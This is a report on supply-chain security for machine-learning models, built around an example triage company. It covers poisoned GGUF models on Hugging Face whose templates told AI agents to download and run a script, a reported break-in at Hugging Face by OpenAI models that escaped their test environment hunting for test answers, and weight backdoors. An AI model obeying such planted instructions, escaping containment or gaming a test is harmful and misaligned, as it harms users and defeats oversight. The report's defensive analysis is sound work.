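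ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) confirms that copies from before 26 November contain the malware but not the trigger. Pinning to one of those copies would have blocked the later harmful update but still approved a file containing malware.

An early pin would still have been useful, because the mismatch on 26 November would have given the user a reason to ask why a finished model's template had changed. In *Silent Injection*, Hinds and Kammel examined 1,668 popular projects that use Hugging Face's Transformers library and found that 99% loaded models in a way that would let someone substitute a different version unnoticed. Those projects don't necessarily use GGUF files, but people who run GGUF models may be no more careful.

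According to Hugging Face's *2024 Security Feature Highlights*, the platform automatically scans every upload for known malware, leaked passwords and dangerous code in pickle files, an older format that can run code when a program loads it. But the malware scan covers only files under 2 gigabytes, as Cornelißen (2026) notes in *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face*. One of the Mir2k models has nine billion weights, which exceed that limit even at two bits each. According to ThreatRoundup, antivirus programs and pickle scanners did not flag the live files.

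A structural check could have found the hidden program on the first day. A GGUF file begins with a list of its weights' locations and sizes, so a checker can calculate where the file should end and detect any data after that point. Malspark has published a free tool that does this. Software for the safetensors format already rejects files that contain unexplained data.

The triage company also needs this check at B4. Even if it rebuilds the contractor's quantized model and the weights, tokenizer, template and settings all match, the file could still contain an extra program. The company should therefore confirm that the parts it has checked account for every byte of the file, or assemble a new file from those parts and use that instead.

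The other three models came from an account named timdedid, and their templates were malicious from the start. When a user's message contained a common phrase, the template instructed any AI agent that could run commands to download and run a script. Malspark couldn't recover the script, so its purpose is unknown. A pinned hash would not have protected users from these models, but anyone who read the template before loading the model could have seen the instruction.

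Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories by 28 November, about a week after the first upload. On 29 November, Cornelißen looked up a model from the timdedid account on Ollama, another model library. Its listed SHA-256 hash matched the malicious file's, so Cornelißen could identify it without downloading it. The page showed 173 downloads.

The scan doesn't show that the other 3.27 million repositories are safe. It searched for suspicious templates and leftover data, which wouldn't reveal a backdoor in the weights, and it covered only what was online that day. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) reports that in May 2026 a repository imitating an OpenAI release became one of the most popular on the site. It had more than 200,000 downloads before Hugging Face removed it, over 80 times as many as Malspark's five combined. Users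 who followed a link from OpenAI's website would have reached the genuine model.

### A break-in at the host

In July 2026 intruders got into Hugging Face's own systems. OpenAI later said the intruders were AI models that had escaped its test environment, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). The models appear to have been looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. They got in through a malicious dataset that made Hugging Face's processing servers run code, and so crossed the boundary between someone who uploads a dataset and the company that hosts it.

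The agents' intrusion lasted about two and a half days, from 11 to 13 July, according to Dubach's reconstruction in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. A monitoring system that uses a language model to sort security alerts flagged it. Several security tools had produced warning signs, but noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* notes that nobody connected them during the attack. Giving those signs a higher priority would have been the most direct way to catch the intrusion sooner.

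There is no evidence that the intruders altered anyone else's hosted files, which would be the main concern for people who download models. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, reported no sign of tampering with public models or datasets. The later timeline, quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), identifies five datasets as the only customer content that the agents accessed. The agents did leave data in public datasets, but they controlled those datasets themselves.

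The intruders gained permission to write to some of Hugging Face's source code repositories, but the company found no unauthorised changes there. It also found that the hashes of its published software packages and container images matched the expected values. This match is good evidence against tampering only if the intruders couldn't also change the expected values.

All these findings come from Hugging Face, which had help from outside forensic specialists. Dubach found no published outside assessment by 16 August. Dubach also warns that the agents' write access doesn't mean they altered a file, or that an altered file reached a user.

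A user can test part of the company's account without seeing its logs. Suppose the triage company had downloaded its base model in June. What a matching hash would show after the break-in depends on where the reference hash came from:

| Source of the reference hash | What a match would show |
|---|---|
| The model's page on Hugging Face, read after the break-in | The download arrived intact, but an intruder could have replaced both the model and the hash |
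| The same page, copied into the company's own records in June | The model hasn't changed since June |
| The publisher's own website | The model is the one the publisher released, unless someone also broke into that website |

The host's own hash is little use after a break-in unless somebody saved it elsewhere beforehand. For a popular model, thousands of people may have older copies, and any of them could detect a change by comparing hashes. An attacker would be more likely to escape detection with a model uploaded during the break-in, because nobody would have an earlier copy.

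### What gave the attackers away

The first warning usually came from something other than the four controls. Freund noticed slow logins, Ultralytics users noticed a problem, and a machine at FutureSearch crashed. Malspark ran a special scan, and Hugging Face's monitoring flagged suspicious activity. Only how the PyTorch impostor was discovered remains unexplained.

The public record makes these controls look worse than they are, because it contains the attacks that got past them or arrived where nobody was checking. When a hash check stops a bad file, an engineer usually deletes it and downloads another copy, and nobody writes a report.

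If the triage company waited a week before installing any new release, it would have avoided the malicious versions of Ultralytics and LiteLLM, and probably the PyTorch impostor. It would not have avoided xz, which went undetected for 34 days. Waiting would also delay urgent security fixes, so the company would need a way to make exceptions. The wait helps only if someone finds the problem during that week, either people who installed the release sooner or the repositories and security companies that can scan it.

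### Incidents and controls

The table shows what each control could have done if somebody had used it properly. "Earlier hash" means a hash that the user recorded before the attack. An ordinary checksum would have caught none of these compromises, because every file arrived exactly as the attacker had sent it.

| Incident | Questionnaire | Code review | Earlier hash | Signature or provenance record | Comparison with source, or rebuild |
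|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch, 2022 | Could reveal the unclaimed package name | No | Yes, if it came from PyTorch's own copy | Yes, if the installer had required PyTorch's signature | Yes |
| xz, 2024 | Could reveal how few people checked changes | Only if someone read the release archive | Only until the user upgraded | No, a maintainer had signed the release | Yes, but honest releases also differed |
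| Ultralytics, 2024 | Could reveal the old access token | No | Only until the user upgraded | Not for the first two versions, but yes for the last two | Yes |
| LiteLLM, 2026 | Could reveal which credentials the scanner could reach | No | Only until the user upgraded | Yes, if the project issued records and users required them | Yes |
| Mir2k models, 2026 | No, the supplier was the attacker | Could reveal the trigger in the template, but not the hidden program | Blocked the trigger but accepted the hidden program | No, the attacker could have signed the files | Yes, if it covered every byte |
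| timdedid models, 2026 | No, the supplier was the attacker | Yes, if someone read the template | No | No, the attacker could have signed the files | Yes, for the template |
| Hugging Face break-in, 2026 | Only weaknesses the company knew about | Might have found the flaw in the dataset software | Would have revealed an altered model | Would have revealed an altered model if the publisher kept the key elsewhere | Often impossible, because records are incomplete |

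Comparing a package with its source does best in this table, and the malicious versions of xz, Ultralytics and LiteLLM all differed from the code in their public repositories. But somebody has to make the comparison for every release, and an attacker who knows about the check will try to get the malicious code through review and into the source instead.

The table includes only compromises that somebody detected, and compromises that cause symptoms, such as slow or crashing computers, are easier to detect. Suppose 50 of 100 compromises cause symptoms. If people discover 45 of those and five of the others, 90% of the known incidents will have caused symptoms, compared with half of all the compromises.

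None of the six incidents involved poisoned training data or a backdoor in a model's weights. Attackers may find it easier and more profitable to steal passwords, but poisoning may also go unnoticed. A poisoned triage model would not cause a crash or slow logins. If it told a patient with chest pain to stay at home, the company would probably record an ordinary model error, and the incident would not appear in a table like this one.

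## How much the controls catch together

The triage company would use questionnaires, code reviews and hash checks together, so it needs to know how much they catch as a group. Nobody appears to have measured this for machine learning products. The company can estimate it from each control's detection rate, but the most obvious way of combining the rates gives misleading answers.

### The formula for independent controls

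Suppose control *i* catches a share *p*ᵢ of all compromises and so misses 1 − *p*ᵢ. If the controls' misses are unrelated, the chance that every control misses is the product of the separate chances. The share they catch together is then

*P* = 1 − ∏ᵢ (1 − *p*ᵢ)

If controls missed compromises independently of each other, two that each catch half of all compromises would catch 75% together, and five would catch 97%. A company could then catch nearly all compromises by combining several mediocre controls.

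The formula holds only if the controls' misses are independent, which is rarely true here. A compromise that got past a hash check was probably already in the file when the publisher hashed it, so a second hash check will probably miss it too.

### A worked example

The figures in this example are assumptions chosen to keep the arithmetic simple. Half of all attacks swap a file, 30% put malicious code into a proposed change, and 20% poison a supplier's data before the supplier hashes it.

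| Attack | Share of attacks | Hashes catch | Review catches | Questionnaires catch | All three catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped file | 50% | 100% | 0% | 5% | 100% |
| Malicious code | 30% | 0% | 40% | 10% | 46% |
| Poisoned supplier data | 20% | 0% | 0% | 20% | 20% |
| **All attacks** | **100%** | **50%** | **12%** | **9.5%** | **68%** |

The 100% figure for hashes is correct only if the company has a trustworthy reference hash for every file. The 40% figure for review is within the wide range found in experiments with human reviewers.

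Applying the formula to the three averages in the bottom row gives

1 − 0.5 × 0.88 × 0.905 ≈ 60%

A better method is to combine the controls separately for each type of attack, then weight the results by how common each type is. For malicious code, review and questionnaires together catch 1 − 0.6 × 0.9 = 46%. The total is

0.5 × 100% + 0.3 × 46% + 0.2 × 20% ≈ 68%

The first answer is too low because the controls catch different attacks. Every attack that code review catches is one that hashes miss.

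The same formula can also give a result that is far too high. If the company adds a second hash check with the same reference hash, the formula gives 80%. The real figure stays at 68% because the first check already catches every swapped file and neither check detects the other attacks.

*Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent* (2026) describes a real case of this problem in software for processing a satellite catalogue. Two programs checked each other's results, but both took the meanings of the catalogue's status codes from the same list. Some of those meanings were wrong, and comparing the results could not reveal the errors because both programs shared them. No one noticed the errors until someone checked the catalogue's own documentation.

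The table also shows what a company would lose by dropping a control. The total falls from 68% to 20% without hashes, to 57% without review, and to 62% without questionnaires. Questionnaires contribute the least overall, but they are the only control in the example that catches any poisoned data.

### An attacker who can choose

The 68% figure depends on the mix of attacks, which can change. If swapped files fell to 10% of attacks and poisoned data rose to 60%, the same controls would catch only 36%.

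An attacker who knew about the controls and could carry out any of the three attacks would poison the supplier's data, which the company would catch 20% of the time. Few attackers can choose freely among the three, since someone who has stolen a file server's password may have no way to reach the supplier's data. But a company facing a capable attacker should give more weight to its lowest catch rate than to its average.

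If the company can afford only one improvement, it could train its code reviewers until they caught 80% of malicious changes, or pay nurses to reread 30,000 of the million messages it bought. If 100 messages are poisoned and a nurse recognises half of the poisoned ones she reads, the rereading would catch about 78% of poisoned datasets.

| Improvement | Catch rate over all attacks | Weakest point |
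|---|---|---|
| None | 68% | Poisoned data, 20% |
| Better code review | 79% | Poisoned data, 20% |
| Nurses reread 30,000 messages | 80% | Malicious code, 46% |

The two improvements look almost equal on average, but only the rereading hinders an attacker who can choose. An attacker who poisoned ten messages instead of 100 would lower the nurses' catch rate to about 14%, so the company would have to reconsider the 46% too.

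### Reviewers who miss the same things

Some attacks of the same type are harder to spot than others, so dividing attacks into types doesn't solve the whole problem. Suppose two reviewers each catch 40% of malicious changes. If their misses were independent, they would catch 1 − 0.6² = 64% together.

Now suppose that half of the malicious changes are fairly obvious, so each reviewer catches 80% of them, and the other half are so well disguised that neither reviewer catches any. Each reviewer still catches 40% overall. Together they catch 96% of the obvious half and none of the other, or 48% in total. A third reviewer would raise this only to 49.6%, and no number of similar reviewers could raise it above 50%.

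Eckhardt and Lee (1985) worked out the general rule in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, a report for NASA. They were studying N-version programming, in which separate teams write the same program and a computer compares the programs' outputs. In terms of code review, let *θ*(*x*) be the chance that a randomly chosen reviewer misses change *x*. Two reviewers who work separately both miss it with probability *θ*(*x*)². Averaged over all malicious changes, the chance that both miss is

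E[*θ*²] = (E[*θ*])² + Var(*θ*)

The first term is the probability that both reviewers miss a change if their misses are independent. The second is the variance of *θ*, which measures how much the changes differ in difficulty. Variance can't be negative, so differences in difficulty always make a pair of similar reviewers worse than the first term alone predicts, even if they don't talk to each other or copy each other's work. In the example, the average miss rate is 0.6 and the variance is 0.16, so both reviewers miss 0.36 + 0.16 = 52% of the changes.

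Littlewood and Miller later extended the rule to versions produced by different methods. For two different kinds of control, *A* and *B*, the chance that both miss is

E[*θ*ₐ*θ*ᵦ] = E[*θ*ₐ] E[*θ*ᵦ] + Cov(*θ*ₐ, *θ*ᵦ)

where *ₐ* and *ᵦ* mark the two controls. The covariance is negative if one control tends to do well where the other does badly. Hashes and code review are like this in the worked example. Independent controls with their average rates would both miss 44% of attacks, but these two both miss only 38%. A company therefore usually gains more from a different kind of check than from another copy of one it already has.

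### Experiments with independently written programs

Knight and Leveson (1986) tested the independence assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides, from radar data, whether to launch an interceptor missile. They worked from the same specification, with no contact between the universities. Each version had to pass 200 tests before the researchers ran it on a million more. Several versions failed on the same input far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

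Some supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson published a reply accusing them of misdescribing it. A recent repetition supports the original result. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the same specification to AI coding agents, using five tools, 23 models and three programming languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 tests. When these 48 programs were run on a million inputs, two or more failed together on 429 of them, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

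Most of the shared failures came from one geometry mistake. To decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which is sometimes larger than the smallest circle that contains them. Using a different tool didn't reliably prevent shared failures. Of the 158 pairs of faulty programs from different tools, 87 failed on exactly the same inputs.

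Redundancy still helped. When Ron and colleagues let every possible group of three programs vote, the average number of failures fell from 387 to 131 per million. The worst single program failed 10,469 times, and the worst group failed 419 times. Voting can overrule a mistake only when just one of the three programs makes it.

These experiments concern writing programs, not reviewing them, and a company normally blocks a change if any reviewer objects, rather than taking a vote. Even so, the triage company shouldn't assume that AI reviewers from two suppliers miss different flaws. It could test this by giving both reviewers the same planted flaws and counting how many they both miss.

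### What false alarms do to a good detection rate

When compromises are rare, any control can have the same false alarm problem as AI reviewers. Let *π* be the share of artifacts that are compromised, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false alarm rate. The number of false alarms for each real catch is

(1 − *π*) *f* / (*π* *d*)

Suppose one artifact in 10,000 is compromised and a control falsely flags 1% of clean artifacts. If the control caught every compromise, it would raise about 100 false alarms per real catch, so only about one alarm in 101 would be genuine. If it caught 40% of compromises, it would raise about 250 false alarms per real catch.

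Adding controls produces more false alarms if any one of them can block an artifact. Three controls that each wrongly reject 1% of sound artifacts, independently, would together reject about 3%, or roughly 300 for every compromise. The company could instead block a change only when two reviewers both object. If their false alarms were independent, there would be about one per compromise. But in the earlier example, this rule would catch only 32% of the malicious changes, compared with 48% if either reviewer could block a change.

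The time each alarm takes is the main concern in practice. An engineer can usually resolve a hash mismatch in a few minutes by downloading the file again from a trusted source. A suspicious line in a training script may take half an hour to investigate, so 100 false alarms would take 50 hours. If tired engineers dismissed half of the genuine alarms, a control that detects 40% of compromises would stop only 20%.

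The company can keep the workload manageable by using an automated check to select what a person examines closely, and by blocking automatically only on checks that rarely go wrong, such as hash comparisons.

### Controls that depend on one another

The calculations so far have treated each control as a separate filter, but some controls are much more useful when they supply what another control needs.

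A questionnaire catches only 5% of swapped files in the worked example. But if the company also uses it to request the SHA-256 hash of every file, and the broker sends the hashes separately from the data, the company can check the files against them and catch the rest. A code review protects the chatbot only if the training run uses the code that the reviewer read. If a quarter of training runs used unreviewed code from engineers' laptops, a 40% detection rate would fall to 30% on average, and an attacker who knew about the laptops could avoid review altogether.

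To connect code review with hash checks, the reviewer should approve an exact hash of the code, and the training system should reject anything else. In *Deploying Code*, a chapter of a Google book on building secure systems, Spradlin, Lodato and colleagues recommend this approach for deployment. They argue that earlier controls have little effect if someone can bypass them by deploying directly to production. They therefore recommend that production servers check what is being deployed as well as who is deploying it, and require proof that the approved process produced it. They also recommend reviewing settings the same way as code.

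Even this arrangement needs an emergency bypass for urgent repairs, which an attacker might also use. Spradlin and colleagues suggest logging and auditing every use of the bypass. They also warn that requiring a second person's approval doesn't protect against two insiders working together or one attacker who controls two accounts.

An approval can also be genuine but out of date. Koch (2026) points out in *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* that a signed approval may refer to an earlier version of an artifact, and a correct test result may belong to the wrong version of the code. Suppose the nurses approve a dataset on Monday and the broker sends a "corrected" copy on Wednesday. The nurses' report must include the hash of Monday's files, so that nobody can use it to admit Wednesday's. Koch proposes checking the approval again just before an action such as deployment.

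### Enforcing the chain with in-toto

Keeping track of all these hashes and approvals by hand would be tedious and easy to get wrong. The in-toto system can automate much of the work. Torres-Arias, Afzali and colleagues (2019) describe how it works in *in-toto*:

1. The project's owner writes and signs a layout. This file lists the required steps, the keys that may sign each one, the files each step may use or create, and an expiry date.
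2. Whoever performs a step, whether a person or a machine, signs a record called a link. It contains the command they ran and the hashes of the files that went in and came out.
3. Before installation, a program checks the layout's signature and expiry date. It then checks that every step has enough links signed with permitted keys.
4. The program compares the hashes between steps. If the layout says that a file passes from one step to another, its hash must be the same in both links.
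5. The program runs any further inspections in the layout, such as unpacking the release to look for unexpected files.

In the triage example, the link for training would include the hash of the finished weights, and the link for quantization would include the hash of the weights the contractor received. If an insider replaced the weights in storage between the two steps, the hashes would differ and the servers would refuse the release. Checking only the final file's signature wouldn't reveal the swap, because the contractor would have signed the converted version of the insider's weights in good faith.

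These guarantees assume that nobody has stolen a signing key and that everyone who holds one is honest. A thief with the contractor's key could sign a false record of the quantization step but not of the others. A thief with the layout key could rewrite all the rules, so the owner should keep that key offline.

Torres-Arias and colleagues examined 30 attacks on software supply chains from 2010 to 2019 and assessed how three existing in-toto installations would have fared against them. All three would have detected the tampering in the 23 attacks that involved no compromised signing key. Their results differed only on the other seven.

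| Installation | Attacks it would have detected | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Control Plane's cloud software | 25 of 30 | 83% |
| Debian's independent rebuilds | 27 of 30 | 90% |
| Datadog's monitoring plug-ins | 30 of 30 | 100% |

The two stronger installations did better because of their rules. For example, several machines had to produce the same build, or the final package had to match the developers' signed source code. Such differences in the rules matter more than whether a company uses in-toto.

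These percentages come from reading about past attacks rather than repeating them, although Purdue University (2021) described the work as "experiments" that recreated more than 30 compromises. The analysis assumes that the victims had set up in-toto correctly and that their users had checked the results. The attackers hadn't planned for in-toto, and might have attacked differently if they had.

### How SLSA grades the evidence

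A link or provenance record is only as trustworthy as the system that produced it. SLSA, short for Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts, is an industry specification that grades such systems. SLSA's *Build* track has three levels above zero:

| Level | Requirement | What it mainly protects against |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A record of how the package was built | Mistakes |
| 2 | A signed record from a hosted build service | Tampering after the build |
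| 3 | A build service hardened against interference | Tampering during the build |

The difference between levels 2 and 3 matters in cases like Ultralytics, where a genuine record accompanied a package that attackers had altered during the build. Version 1.2 of SLSA added a track for source code. Level 2 of that track covers the history of changes, and level 3 requires technical rules, such as mandatory review, to be enforced continuously.

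A company can use SLSA to decide which records to accept and in-toto to check that they fit together. For example, it could require a level 3 build for every package that crosses B2.

SLSA doesn't measure whether code is well written or whether its producer is honest, so the Mir2k account could have published its malicious models with perfect records. A package's SLSA level also doesn't cover the packages it depends on, so the company would have to check each of those separately.

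Another gap is in the records of AI agents that write code. In *Agentic process evidence*, Kainan and Hershman (2026), of the software company JFrog, note that a code change normally doesn't identify the agent session behind it, the model that wrote it or the tools the model used. They propose a design for a signed record that links each session to the resulting change, but don't report how it performs in use.

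### Matching recommended practices to past attacks

Companies often choose their controls from published frameworks. In *Closing the Chain*, Hamer, Hines and colleagues (2025) compared such frameworks with the xz backdoor, the SolarWinds attack and the Log4j flaw. In the SolarWinds attack, intruders inserted malware into network management software during its build, and thousands of customers installed the signed software. Log4j, a popular Java library, contained an accidental flaw that attackers later exploited.

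The researchers read 106 reports on these cases, identified 114 techniques that attackers had used, and matched those techniques to 73 recommended tasks from ten frameworks. Because such matching is subjective, they used four methods, one of which involved a language model, and kept the matches that at least three of the four methods produced.

The paper calculates two percentages for each framework. Coverage is the share of the framework's tasks that would hinder at least one technique in the attack. Completeness is the share of all the useful tasks identified in the paper that the framework includes.

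| Framework | SolarWinds coverage | SolarWinds completeness | xz coverage | xz completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST 800-161, a US guide to supply chain risk | 57% | 68% | 45% | 69% |
| The US government's self-attestation form | 55% | 43% | 48% | 48% |
| SLSA | 50% | 8% | 33% | 7% |
| All ten frameworks together | 42% | 92% | 32% | 90% |

Neither percentage is a detection rate. Hamer and colleagues found 37 tasks that would have hindered the SolarWinds attackers, and the ten frameworks together include 34 of them, or 92%. A company with all those tasks in place might stop nearly all similar attacks, because an attack with many stages can fail at any one, or it might stop far fewer than 92%, because a task can hinder a technique without preventing it.

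SLSA's 8% is also easy to misread, because SLSA has only six tasks in this comparison, three of which would have helped against SolarWinds. A short specification about trustworthy builds can't include most of the 37 useful tasks, but it could still be the best defence against tampering during a build.

Hamer and colleagues also ranked the tasks by multiplying the number of attacks each would hinder by the number of techniques it would hinder. Limiting people's access according to their role came first, followed by monitoring systems and protecting network boundaries. Hash checks, signatures and code review did not make the top ten. This method favours broad measures, so a task that slightly hinders 30 techniques can rank above one that reliably blocks two. Hamer and colleagues left measuring how well each task works to future research.

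They found three useful tasks that none of the ten frameworks included: supporting the open-source projects a company relies on, scanning its working environments for suspicious behaviour, and arranging in advance to work with partners during an incident. A questionnaire based on these frameworks could easily have the same gaps. *The "4W+1H" of Software Supply Chain Security Checklist for Critical Infrastructure* (Dong, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compiles 80 questions from existing frameworks and other guidance, sorted by phase and by who should answer. The triage company could start from this list, but would need to add questions about datasets and weights.

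### A plan for the triage company

The company can combine the controls into one plan. Each boundary between phases needs a check suited to what crosses it and a signed record that the next phase can verify.

- B1, bought data: The contract requires the broker to supply a hash for every file and to name everyone who could change it. The company hashes the files on arrival. Nurses reread a random sample, along with every message that pairs a dangerous symptom with "stay at home", which would catch the thermometer attack much sooner than random reading. Poisoned messages with less obvious errors could still get through.
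- B2, downloaded models and packages: Engineers pin every file and indirect dependency to a hash from the publisher's own site. They wait a week before installing new releases, except for urgent security fixes. They compare packages with their source code and read any templates or scripts that come with a model. None of this would reveal a backdoor that the publisher, knowingly or not, had trained into the weights.
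- B3, new training code: Engineers keep changes small and put data proportions and other settings through the same review. Each request asks for a security review, and one reviewer reads the code before seeing its description. The training system accepts only the approved hash. The reviewers may still share a blind spot.
- B4, quantization: The contractor signs a full record of the conversion. The company repeats the conversion, compares the results and makes sure that it can account for every byte. It then tests the quantized model, though a backdoor with a rare trigger would probably survive these tests.
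- B5, release to servers: Each server checks the complete list of files and the signed records from all earlier steps, then loads exactly the bytes it checked. Two people must approve any emergency bypass. These checks can't reveal a problem that was already in the approved release.

If the company can repeat the conversion at B4 cheaply, it may not need the contractor. Doing the conversion in-house would remove one boundary, along with a questionnaire, a contract and outsiders' access to the weights.

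Training, which takes place between B3 and B4, also needs a record. The training machine should sign the hashes of the dataset, base model, code and settings it used and of the weights it produced. An intruder who controlled that machine could still alter the weights before it signed them. Repeating the training wouldn't easily reveal the alteration, because even untampered runs often produce slightly different weights. The company should therefore let very few people use the machine and keep its logs somewhere else.

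The hash checks and the rule at B5 are the best place to start because they take little effort and rarely raise false alarms. Rereading messages takes more effort, but it addresses the weakest point in the worked example. Longer questionnaires can wait until someone has time to check the answers.

The company should also test the plan by planting harmless compromises, after telling staff that such tests will happen. It could change one byte of a release, add a faulty filter to a pull request and put mislabelled messages into a test copy of the bought data. Recording which controls catch each compromise would show where the controls overlap, so the company wouldn't have to assume that their misses are independent.

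Such tests can expose large gaps but can't show that the remaining risk is tiny. If the controls caught all of 20 planted compromises, the true miss rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. Showing that it was below one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 tests without a miss. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* likewise argues that experiments can't justify assuming independent failures when the required failure rate is extremely low. Planted compromises also resemble the attacks the company's own staff can imagine, and a real attacker may think of something else.
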